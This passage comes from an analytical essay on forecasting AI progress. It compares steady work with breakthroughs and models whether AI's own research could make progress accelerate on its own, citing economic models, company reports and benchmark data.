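The number of ideas also matters. Armstrong and Sotala note that AI would be easier to predict if any one of several different insights could lead to it, but they say we would need good grounds to assume this. The table gives each idea a 5% chance per year.

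| What the goal needs | Expected wait in years |
|---|---|
| One particular idea | 20 |
| Any one of four ideas | 5.4 |
| All four, with researchers looking for them at the same time | 41 |
| All four, each findable only after the one before | 80 |

A constant 5% chance each year would also justify the old joke that AI is always 20 years away, because the expected wait would always be 20 years. In Armstrong and Sotala's collection, 21 of 62 expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. They suspect this reflects poor forecasting, because predictions by non-experts and predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

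### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines how often progress came in large steps across 38 historical trends in technology. It measures each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled. For example, explosives became about four times as powerful for their weight over roughly a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons were more than 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as the explosives before them. AI Impacts counts that jump as about 7,000 years of progress.

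| Size of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| At least 10 years of progress | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 15 |
| At least 100 years, and clearly outside the past trend | 12 |

On average, the large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. That figure is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends it thought likely to contain jumps. Most progress came in smaller steps, but large jumps were common enough that forecasters shouldn't ignore them.

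Some jumps had a gradual cause. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aircraft had been improving in speed and range since 1903, but they couldn't set the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles. A forecaster could have predicted the jump by tracking the range of aircraft, but not from past crossing records alone.

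A jump can also mark the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After a new class of superconductors appeared in the 1980s, the record temperature rose 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump shouldn't assume the old pace will return.

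Jumps were much more common in incidental features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. This is some reason to expect fewer surprises in a broad index of AI ability than in a single narrow benchmark.

### Steady progress in algorithms

The two AI trends in the collection, chess and image recognition, had no jump of ten years or more. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), published by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers game playing (chess and Go), logic puzzles, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and similar planning problems, and machine learning. In these areas, better algorithms generally contributed 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware. Progress was usually incremental and fairly smooth over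 several years. Chess programs, for instance, gained around 50 rating points a year for four decades.

Progress looks smooth partly because it is averaged across problems. In competitions for programs that solve logic puzzles, overall performance improved by 5–15% a year. On individual types of puzzle, the time the best programs needed sometimes barely fell over two years and sometimes fell to a tiny fraction of what it had been.

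Suppose useful ideas of equal size turn up independently, five a year on average. The number in any one year typically varies by √5, or 45% of the average. Over ten years the average is 50 and the typical variation is √50, or 14%. A chart of progress over ten-year periods would therefore look smooth even though every gain came from a sudden idea. It would not look smooth if one idea were worth more than all the others combined.

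AlexNet, the most famous breakthrough in image recognition, looks less sudden when examined closely. The program, from Geoffrey Hinton's team, won a major competition in 2012 with an error rate of about 15%, when rivals had about 25%. Yann LeCun, who had pioneered the type of neural network it used, wrote in an email that Grace quotes that the method was relatively well established. He credited the result to very efficient use of graphics chips, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks. LeCun had an interest in stressing the older work, but his account fits AI Impacts' finding that AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend. That finding is weak evidence either way, because the trend covered just two years of earlier results.

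### Why language models became cheaper to train

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) gives a very similar pace for 2019 to 2026, when the computing power needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold.

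Other recent estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how little training compute later models needed to match an earlier model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its author's best guess and 80% range for all kinds of training.

| Source | Period | Yearly fall in computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.5-fold |
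| Cunningham and colleagues | 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI | Recent years | About 10-fold (2 to 50) |

The two higher figures include post-training, the later stages in which developers refine a model. Later models can also learn from the output of stronger ones, which makes catching up easier. The estimate is uncertain even for the early period, since Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for a bias in the data might make it about a tenth as large.

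All these figures describe a steady yearly rate, which suggests a stream of small improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by removing modern components from a small language model and measuring how much more computing it needed. Most components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer (the 2017 design behind today's language models), reduced it only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped.

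The researchers then trained models of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computing power. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold saving in computing. Because the savings from separate improvements multiply, each improvement's share of the total is calculated from the logarithm of its saving.

| Source of saving | Size | Share |
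|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | About 2.6-fold | 12% |

Two innovations therefore make up 88% of the total. They could still produce a smooth curve, because their value rises as developers use more computing power. Epoch AI gives the Transformer's advantage in these experiments as 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. A 30-fold increase in computing thus raised the advantage about 4.1-fold, which is an elasticity of 0.42. The computing used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so if the elasticity held, the advantage would grow by

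4.1^0.42 ≈ 1.8

times a year without anyone having a new idea. A single breakthrough from 2017 would show up in the data as years of steady algorithmic progress. Measured against an early Transformer instead of an LSTM, that part of the progress would disappear.

If algorithms improve through a steady stream of ideas, they keep improving when computing power stops growing, but if most of the gain comes from using more computing power with the same few ideas, that gain stops too.

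However, this is a very long extrapolation, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, a millionth of the 10²³ that the conclusion concerns. The experiments also mostly leave out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks explain much of the progress. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on it. Abilities rose over a recent year in which training computing hardly grew, and better data explains that more easily than a design that gains from scale does. Improving data is mostly steady work, so the 88% shouldn't be taken as the share of all AI progress that depends on breakthroughs.

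### How long mathematicians wait for a proof

Mathematics offers the best record of how long ideas take to arrive, because people write down when problems are posed and solved. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports an AI Impacts study of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. The share still open after a given time closely fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, as it would if each open conjecture had a constant chance of about 0.6% of being resolved each year. At that rate, the expected wait is 169 years.

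People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make waits in the sample look too short, but they may also remember conjectures because they were hard, which would make waits look too long. Bergal suggests using the result as a starting point for theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble problems in mathematics.

AI has begun to change how fast research advances. Early in 2026, Scientific American reported that language models had yet to produce a proof that would cause much of a stir. By April, models had solved more than half of First Proof, a set of research-level problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years. Alpöge works for Anthropic, as The Week's *Mathematicians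 are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* notes, but anyone can check the result. The conjecture implies that if a formula built from polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is the same non-zero number everywhere, the formula never sends two points to the same place. In Alpöge's example, the determinant is always −2, but the formula sends three points to the same place, Fortune (2026) explains.

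Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances by its then unreleased model Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers says GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, at its first attempt, a problem he had spent a lot of time on, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

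A half-life based on human mathematicians is therefore out of date for at least some kinds of problem. If AI raised the yearly chance tenfold, the expected wait would fall from 169 years to 17. But a burst of solutions may not indicate a new constant rate. Stuff's *New age of mathematics may be dawning thanks to AI* (2026) reports that models have failed on far more problems than they have solved, and that graph theory has been much easier for them than some other fields. Suppose 100 of 1,000 open problems are within a new model's reach. It might solve all of those in a year. Until a better model arrived, the other 900 would then be solved at the old rate of about five a year, rather than the 100 a year someone might extrapolate from the first year.

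The successes also make it harder to distinguish accumulated effort from insight. When a computer can try many approaches and check each one with little computation, finding an idea depends partly on how much computing power is available. Some AI research may work this way, but most ideas for training a better model are harder to check than a counterexample in algebra, because researchers have to run experiments and the benefits of some ideas appear only at large scale.

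### When the same effort buys less

Even steady work may yield less each year. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) calculates that keeping up the doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over the roughly 20 doublings since then, that works out to about 15% more researchers for each doubling than for the one before. With a constant number of researchers, if the first doubling had taken two years, the second would have taken 2.3 and the third 2.6, and ten doublings would have taken about 41 years instead of 20.

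Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as evidence that stable growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors takes more and more research effort. Historical studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same, if we exclude AI's own contribution to research. A forecaster who counts effort should therefore not assume that the next step will take the same effort as the last.

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related argument about intelligence in 2011, in *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that as scientists understand a natural system better, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress, an effect they called the "complexity brake". Allen and Greaves thought that human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought, so the brake would slow AI too. They expected people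 at the end of the century to still be wondering whether the singularity, Kurzweil's term for a period of extremely rapid technological change, was near.

Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen claimed, because its design has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome contains about 50 million bytes of design information after compression, about half of it for the brain, and argued that the brain repeats the same patterns many times. Allen also objected that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns isn't a law of physics. Kurzweil answered that the laws of thermodynamics likewise emerge from huge numbers of small events that nobody can predict individually.

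The genome argument limits how long a description of the brain's design has to be, but we can infer little from it about how long it takes to find one. A proof can fit on a few pages and still take centuries to discover. The weakness in Allen's argument is that developers have built models that write software and prove theorems without first gaining the deep understanding of thought he considered necessary. The slowdown he described doesn't depend on that premise, however, and the history of chips supports it, since the effort behind each doubling of their density grew. That history also supports Kurzweil, because density kept doubling for decades. The two positions are compatible as long as someone keeps paying for more research.

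The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had raised another problem with Kurzweil's curves a decade earlier, in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000). He suspected that Kurzweil chose milestones that fitted the curve. A pessimist could similarly make space exploration appear to decline by starting with Sputnik and Apollo and ending with failed missions to Mars. Lanier thought science advanced in bursts, with physics taking off around 1900 and biology a century later. His objection to the milestones is a good reason to prefer measures fixed in advance, such as yearly competitions, to lists of famous inventions.

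### Were reasoning models a breakthrough?

Reasoning models are the most recent candidate for a breakthrough in AI. Their arrival in 2024 coincided with a jump and a faster trend on several of Epoch AI's measures, the same combination Grace found in other technologies.

The jump from reasoning models fell far short of AI Impacts' standard, though, which is ten years of progress at the old pace. METR's time horizon had been doubling every 196 days, so ten years of progress would be about 18.6 doublings, or a 400,000-fold increase. That standard is very demanding for a field that moves this fast, so the change could still be important.

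The techniques behind OpenAI's first reasoning model were also familiar. Researchers had shown by 2022 that language models answer better when they write out intermediate steps, and AlphaGo had used reinforcement learning years before that. Other developers soon followed OpenAI. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's model within months, using less training compute. Since rivals copied the idea so quickly, they probably weren't far from reaching it themselves.

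Accumulated work may explain the timing. Reinforcement learning teaches very little to a model that almost never succeeds. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts will usually earn no reward in 10,000 attempts, while one that succeeds once in a hundred will earn about 100. Years of larger training runs and better data could have improved models enough for reinforcement learning to start working, much as aircraft had to gain range before they could break the Atlantic record. No published experiment settles how much of the gain came from the new training method and how much from the stronger models it was applied to.

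Reasoning models most plausibly combined a modest new idea with a lot of accumulated work. Developers would probably have found the idea within a few years anyway, because several teams had the ingredients and strong reasons to try them. A long wait for the next idea of this size is therefore less likely. But if AI still needs a different kind of idea, whose ingredients nobody has yet, the wait could be long.

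### Allowing for both

A forecaster who can't tell whether the goal needs another breakthrough can put a probability on each case. Suppose ordinary work will take six years and has an even chance of being enough. Otherwise, the goal also needs an idea that researchers can look for in the meantime and have a 5% chance of finding each year.

| Years from now | Chance of having reached the goal |
|---|---|
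| 6 | 63% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 45 | 95% |

The median time to reach the goal is six years, the same as if no breakthrough were needed, but the average is about 13. A forecast that gives only the median leaves out the nearly one-in-five chance that the goal is more than 20 years away.

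## Whether AI's own research work will speed up progress

A forecaster who counts researcher-years or estimates the yearly chance of a breakthrough needs to know how much research will be done. AI now does some of that research, so each better model could shorten the time to the next one.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Good argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

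Cunningham and colleagues point out that the explosion doesn't necessarily follow, because fully automated research can slow down or speed up. Suppose a machine takes a year to design a successor that works 10% faster. If the next improvement takes 20% more work, the successor needs 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09, years to find it. If this repeats every generation, the tenth design takes more than two years. If each improvement takes only 5% more work than the last, the tenth design takes about eight months.

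The usual term for this process, recursive self-improvement (RSI), has no settled meaning. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that it often refers to full automation of AI research. Other writers use it for any feedback from AI to its own development. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, which is AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. This could happen while people still do part of the research, and might not happen even if AI research is fully automated.

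### When the total elasticity exceeds one

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach a given level of capability. The speed at which A improves depends on research labour, L, and on A itself:

improvement per year = L^λ × A^φ

The exponent λ sets how much extra labour helps, and φ is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to past ones. If φ is above 1, A grows by a larger percentage each year even with constant labour. In traditional industries φ is well below 1, because ideas become harder to find.

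The researchers then add a loop from capability back to research. Higher efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models find improvements faster. The strength of the loop is the product of those two elasticities, so acceleration is self-sustaining if

φ + (elasticity of capability to efficiency) × (elasticity of improvement to capability) > 1

Suppose φ is 0.4 and 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%. If 1% more capability speeds up improvement by 0.15%, the total elasticity is 0.4 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.7. If the speed-up is 0.45%, the total is 1.3. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − total) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that labour and computing power stay constant.

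| Doubling of efficiency | Total 0.7 | Total 1 | Total 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 14.8 months | 12 months | 9.7 months |
| Fifth | 27.6 months | 12 months | 5.2 months |
| Tenth | 78 months | 12 months | 1.8 months |
| All ten together | 30 years | 10 years | 4.7 years |

A feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration can still make progress much faster. With φ at 0.4 and no help from AI, ten doublings would take about 122 years, four times as long as if AI's help raised the total to 0.7.

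With a total of 1.3, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 5.3 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. No real system could do that, so the elasticities would have to fall eventually. Cunningham and colleagues stress that a total above one today won't necessarily stay there.

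### Nine per cent against fifteen

To test the condition against data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of log efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines staff, experiments and AI labour. The calculation assumes that both triple every year, so the return is 1. The last factor, the number of ECI points gained per unit increase in the natural log of efficiency, is estimated from Epoch AI's data at about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points (6.5 × ln 3). The condition therefore holds if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Over seven points, such increases compound to roughly triple research effort. Better models would then supply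 the growth in research effort that companies have had to get by hiring people and buying chips.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. Anthropic's engineers have since reported being about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

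The 9% figure could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain, and a METR survey of technical workers found a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would reduce the figure to 4% per point. Engineers' productivity gains also overstate the effect on research as a whole, which needs experiments as well as labour. But 9% is an average over the whole period. Early coding agents added little, so the most recent points probably added more than the first ones, and the researchers believe the figure is rising.

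The 15% is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate range from about 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain per ECI point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the paper's choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

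By the highest estimate, AI research passed the threshold some time ago. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors described the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. The calibration is better evidence of which quantities matter than of whether the industry has passed the threshold.

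The gain per ECI point can also be estimated from spending, without self-reports. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. Older studies by Epoch AI imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of a model. Even at the top of that range, running AI models as researchers would have to take up about half of research spending before one point raised research effort by 15%. No company publishes this share, but it is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the median researcher's use of coding agents at $2,400 a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% in a month.

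Newer self-reports come closer to the threshold. Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was twice the gain staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling meets the 15% condition only if the two models are at most 4.5 ECI points apart. A gain of 4.5 points takes just under four months at the industry's recent pace of 15 points a year, and about two months at nearly twice that pace. The employees' answers, even taken at face value, therefore don't settle whether the condition is met.

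### If AI did all the research

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the most prominent case for acceleration in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper focuses on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

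By one estimate, once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. At the current pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would grow another 100-fold within months or years, while the number of researchers in America took seventy years to grow that much.

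Under full automation, if doubling efficiency doubles the effective workforce, whether progress accelerates depends only on the return to research, which must be above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of this return for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues find that if the return stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

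These estimates come from limited historical data, and Cunningham and colleagues' rough value of 1 is exactly on the boundary. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, two of Chan's co-authors, studied the same question in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson's finding that past software progress wasn't strong enough to accelerate without AI's additional contribution.

Much of the evidence for that contribution comes from the companies. In a June 2026 report, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise, Anthropic said that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since AI can easily write more of them than a job needs. More relevantly, Anthropic also compared AI and human researchers' decisions about what to do next. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude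 models released in 2025.

Chan and colleagues don't think the threshold has been reached, though they expect newer systems to be approaching it. They describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

### A reproduction number for research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by another route. His measure works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the average number of people each patient infects:

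R = χa/σ

Here, *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next model, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the expression is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then R is 0.75. If the company then reviews and uses AI's contributions more efficiently, so that χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 even though the model is no better. The threshold therefore isn't a particular level of intelligence, and a company could cross it while people still do much of the work.

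Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently found nearly the same condition. His model adds the delay before an improvement helps produce the next one. With R at 1.2 and a six-month development cycle, the effect of a gain can grow by at most 20% per cycle, however much research the company does in between, so it would take almost two years to double. An acceleration that has only just become self-sustaining could therefore look like ordinary progress.

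Fast progress doesn't prove self-amplification either. More chips or more researchers speed up development on both sides of the threshold, and in Burtsev's basic model they don't change R. He concludes that the slope of a benchmark trend can't show which side of the threshold a company is on. To find out, one would have to measure, over several generations of models, how much each gain helped with the next and how much harder the remaining problems became.

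Self-amplification can also fade. In Burtsev's simplest case, σ equals 2/(1 − x), where x is the share of the distance covered to the limit of current methods. If the gain χa stays at 3, R starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 a third of the way to the limit and to 0.75 halfway there. A new method could move the limit and start another period of growth.

Companies may cross the threshold together even if none would alone. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.8 from its own work and gains 0.3 from the other's published ideas, tools and former employees. Their combined R is 1.1. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and Burtsev presents his scenarios as demonstrations rather than forecasts.

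### The work that stays slow

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, shows how much the slow parts of a job hold back the whole. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

When that share becomes instant, s/k disappears and the speed-up is 1/(1 − s).

| Share of work that becomes instant | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
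| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The top row uses Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that Claude led in August 2026. If automation rises from zero by ten percentage points a year, research goes twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight, and ten times as fast after nine. Someone who looked only at the first five years could easily conclude that automation has little effect, although the largest gains come later.

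Few tasks become instant. If AI does 90% of the work at ten times the human speed, the overall speed-up is 5.3 times rather than 10.

The law also assumes that the amount of work left for people doesn't change. It could grow, because people have to check what AI produces. If checking takes 5% of the time the whole job used to take, automating 90% of the job makes it 6.7 times as fast instead of 10. The work could also shrink if researchers choose projects that need less human work, or if AI speeds up the tasks that people still lead.

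Adding researchers can't easily shorten the time it takes to train a model. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can last three months or more. If a company takes a year to develop a model and three months of that is training, it can't develop models more than four times as fast, even if all the other work becomes instant. It could avoid this limit by improving the same model repeatedly after training, or by finding ways to train in less time, but no one knows how much either would help.

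Automation of AI research has been uneven so far. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involve launching one, and 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models. Amdahl's law implies that further gains in monitoring will soon matter much less than gains in the other two.

### Lossy self-improvement

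In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. He thinks companies will lose more to friction and repetition as they use more agents and computing power.

One source of friction, in Lambert's view, is that agents can optimise only narrow targets. An agent can lower a model's error on a single test, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and the best researchers can make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance.

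He also doubts that companies can use huge numbers of agents. A researcher can direct three or four agents, and some can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to try the same ideas. People will still decide which projects get computing power, though he considers that a smaller obstacle.

METR found some evidence of diminishing returns when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only a rough guide.

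In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic's Jack Clark is more optimistic about how much narrow improvements can achieve. He agrees that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but argues that most AI progress comes from scaling up a system, finding what breaks and fixing it. In one Anthropic test, a model has to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

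In that test, agents optimise a single number, which is the kind of task Lambert expects them to do well. In PostTrainBench, a harder test that Clark cites, agents post-train small models. By spring 2026 the best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human teams had made. Clark thinks there is at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement.

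METR's findings at Anthropic count against an early plateau. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing no "evidence for significant bottlenecks" that would prevent further acceleration. Most of the acceleration so far came from people using AI as an assistant, so Anthropic hasn't yet had to coordinate thousands of independent agents, and Lambert's objection applies mainly to that next stage.

### Experiments and computing power

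The need to test ideas limits AI's contribution less if more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. The table holds computing power for experiments constant. In the middle column, pace is √(labour × computing). In the last column, labour and computing can hardly replace each other, and pace is 2/(1/labour + 1/computing).

| Increase in research labour | Pace if thinking can partly replace experiments | Pace if it hardly can |
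|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100-fold | 10 times | 2 times |
| 1,000-fold | 32 times | 2 times |

In the last column, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers only doubles the pace. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use companies' spending to determine which case is closer to the truth, but the data were inconclusive.

Whether AI's research speeds up progress may depend on how large the experiments have to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at full scale. But researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and AI might help them do it better.

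A similar problem arises if new algorithms help only in very large training runs, as suggested by the Transformer's advantage over older designs, which grows with scale. AI could then invent better algorithms that companies can't use until they have more chips. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms of this kind because they expected computing power to keep growing, and that if it stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work in small runs.

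Over a longer period, AI can help pay for its own computing power, because better models bring in more revenue to buy chips. This can make up for a weak software loop, but it works more slowly and is easier to interrupt. For example, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic has set itself a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

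According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this point. That statement is weak evidence against a strong feedback loop, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review does agree that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

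By November, METR estimated that progress in the year since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that AI is speeding up the company's research but it's hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised an analysis from the company.

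In September, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. His call suggests that he takes the acceleration seriously, but it doesn't measure how large the acceleration is.

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, because progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If the two contributed equally before, and training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

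If labour and experiments matter equally to better algorithms, and computing power for experiments grows as before, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report, though both figures are very uncertain. If Anthropic's computing power for experiments also grew faster than before, as Tadepalli suspects, labour has to speed up by less.

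Naam found that progress on real research tasks at OpenAI lagged behind benchmark trends from June to October, which is a reason to doubt that this acceleration extends much beyond benchmarks. OpenAI's figures for a longer period look better. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

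As a rough comparison, METR's formula implies that success rates of 23% and 13% should rise to about 45% and 29% in seven months. This assumes that the time horizon doubles every four months and that β is 0.84, the value implied by Mythos Preview's results. The actual gains were slightly larger, so progress on real tasks at OpenAI seems to have kept up with the benchmark trend since March, even if much of it came before June. But the gap Naam found between benchmark scores and real work remains, and the figures show no clear acceleration beyond the four-month trend.

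### A one-off speed-up or a self-sustaining one

A company's pace of progress can double without the acceleration sustaining itself. Suppose AI multiplies research effort by ten and then stops improving as a researcher, while staff and computing power keep growing as before. With a return to research of 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually becomes ten times what it would otherwise be. If efficiency normally triples each year, this tenfold gain equals 2.1 years of progress (ln 10/ln 3). Progress speeds up for a while, then returns to its old pace as the easy ideas run out.

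A one-off gain is especially likely if AI is good at only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it free cuts it by half. Some processes also have natural limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity, which can become at most twice as efficient. They expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress accelerates until the part AI can't improve holds it back.

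The next table compares the two cases, starting from efficiency that triples every year. The one-off column assumes the tenfold gain in effort has had its full effect. The last column uses a total elasticity of 1.3 and holds labour and computing power constant.

| Doublings of efficiency needed | Old pace | One-off gain | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
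| 20 | 12.6 years | 10.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 30 | 18.9 years | 16.8 years | 3.4 years |

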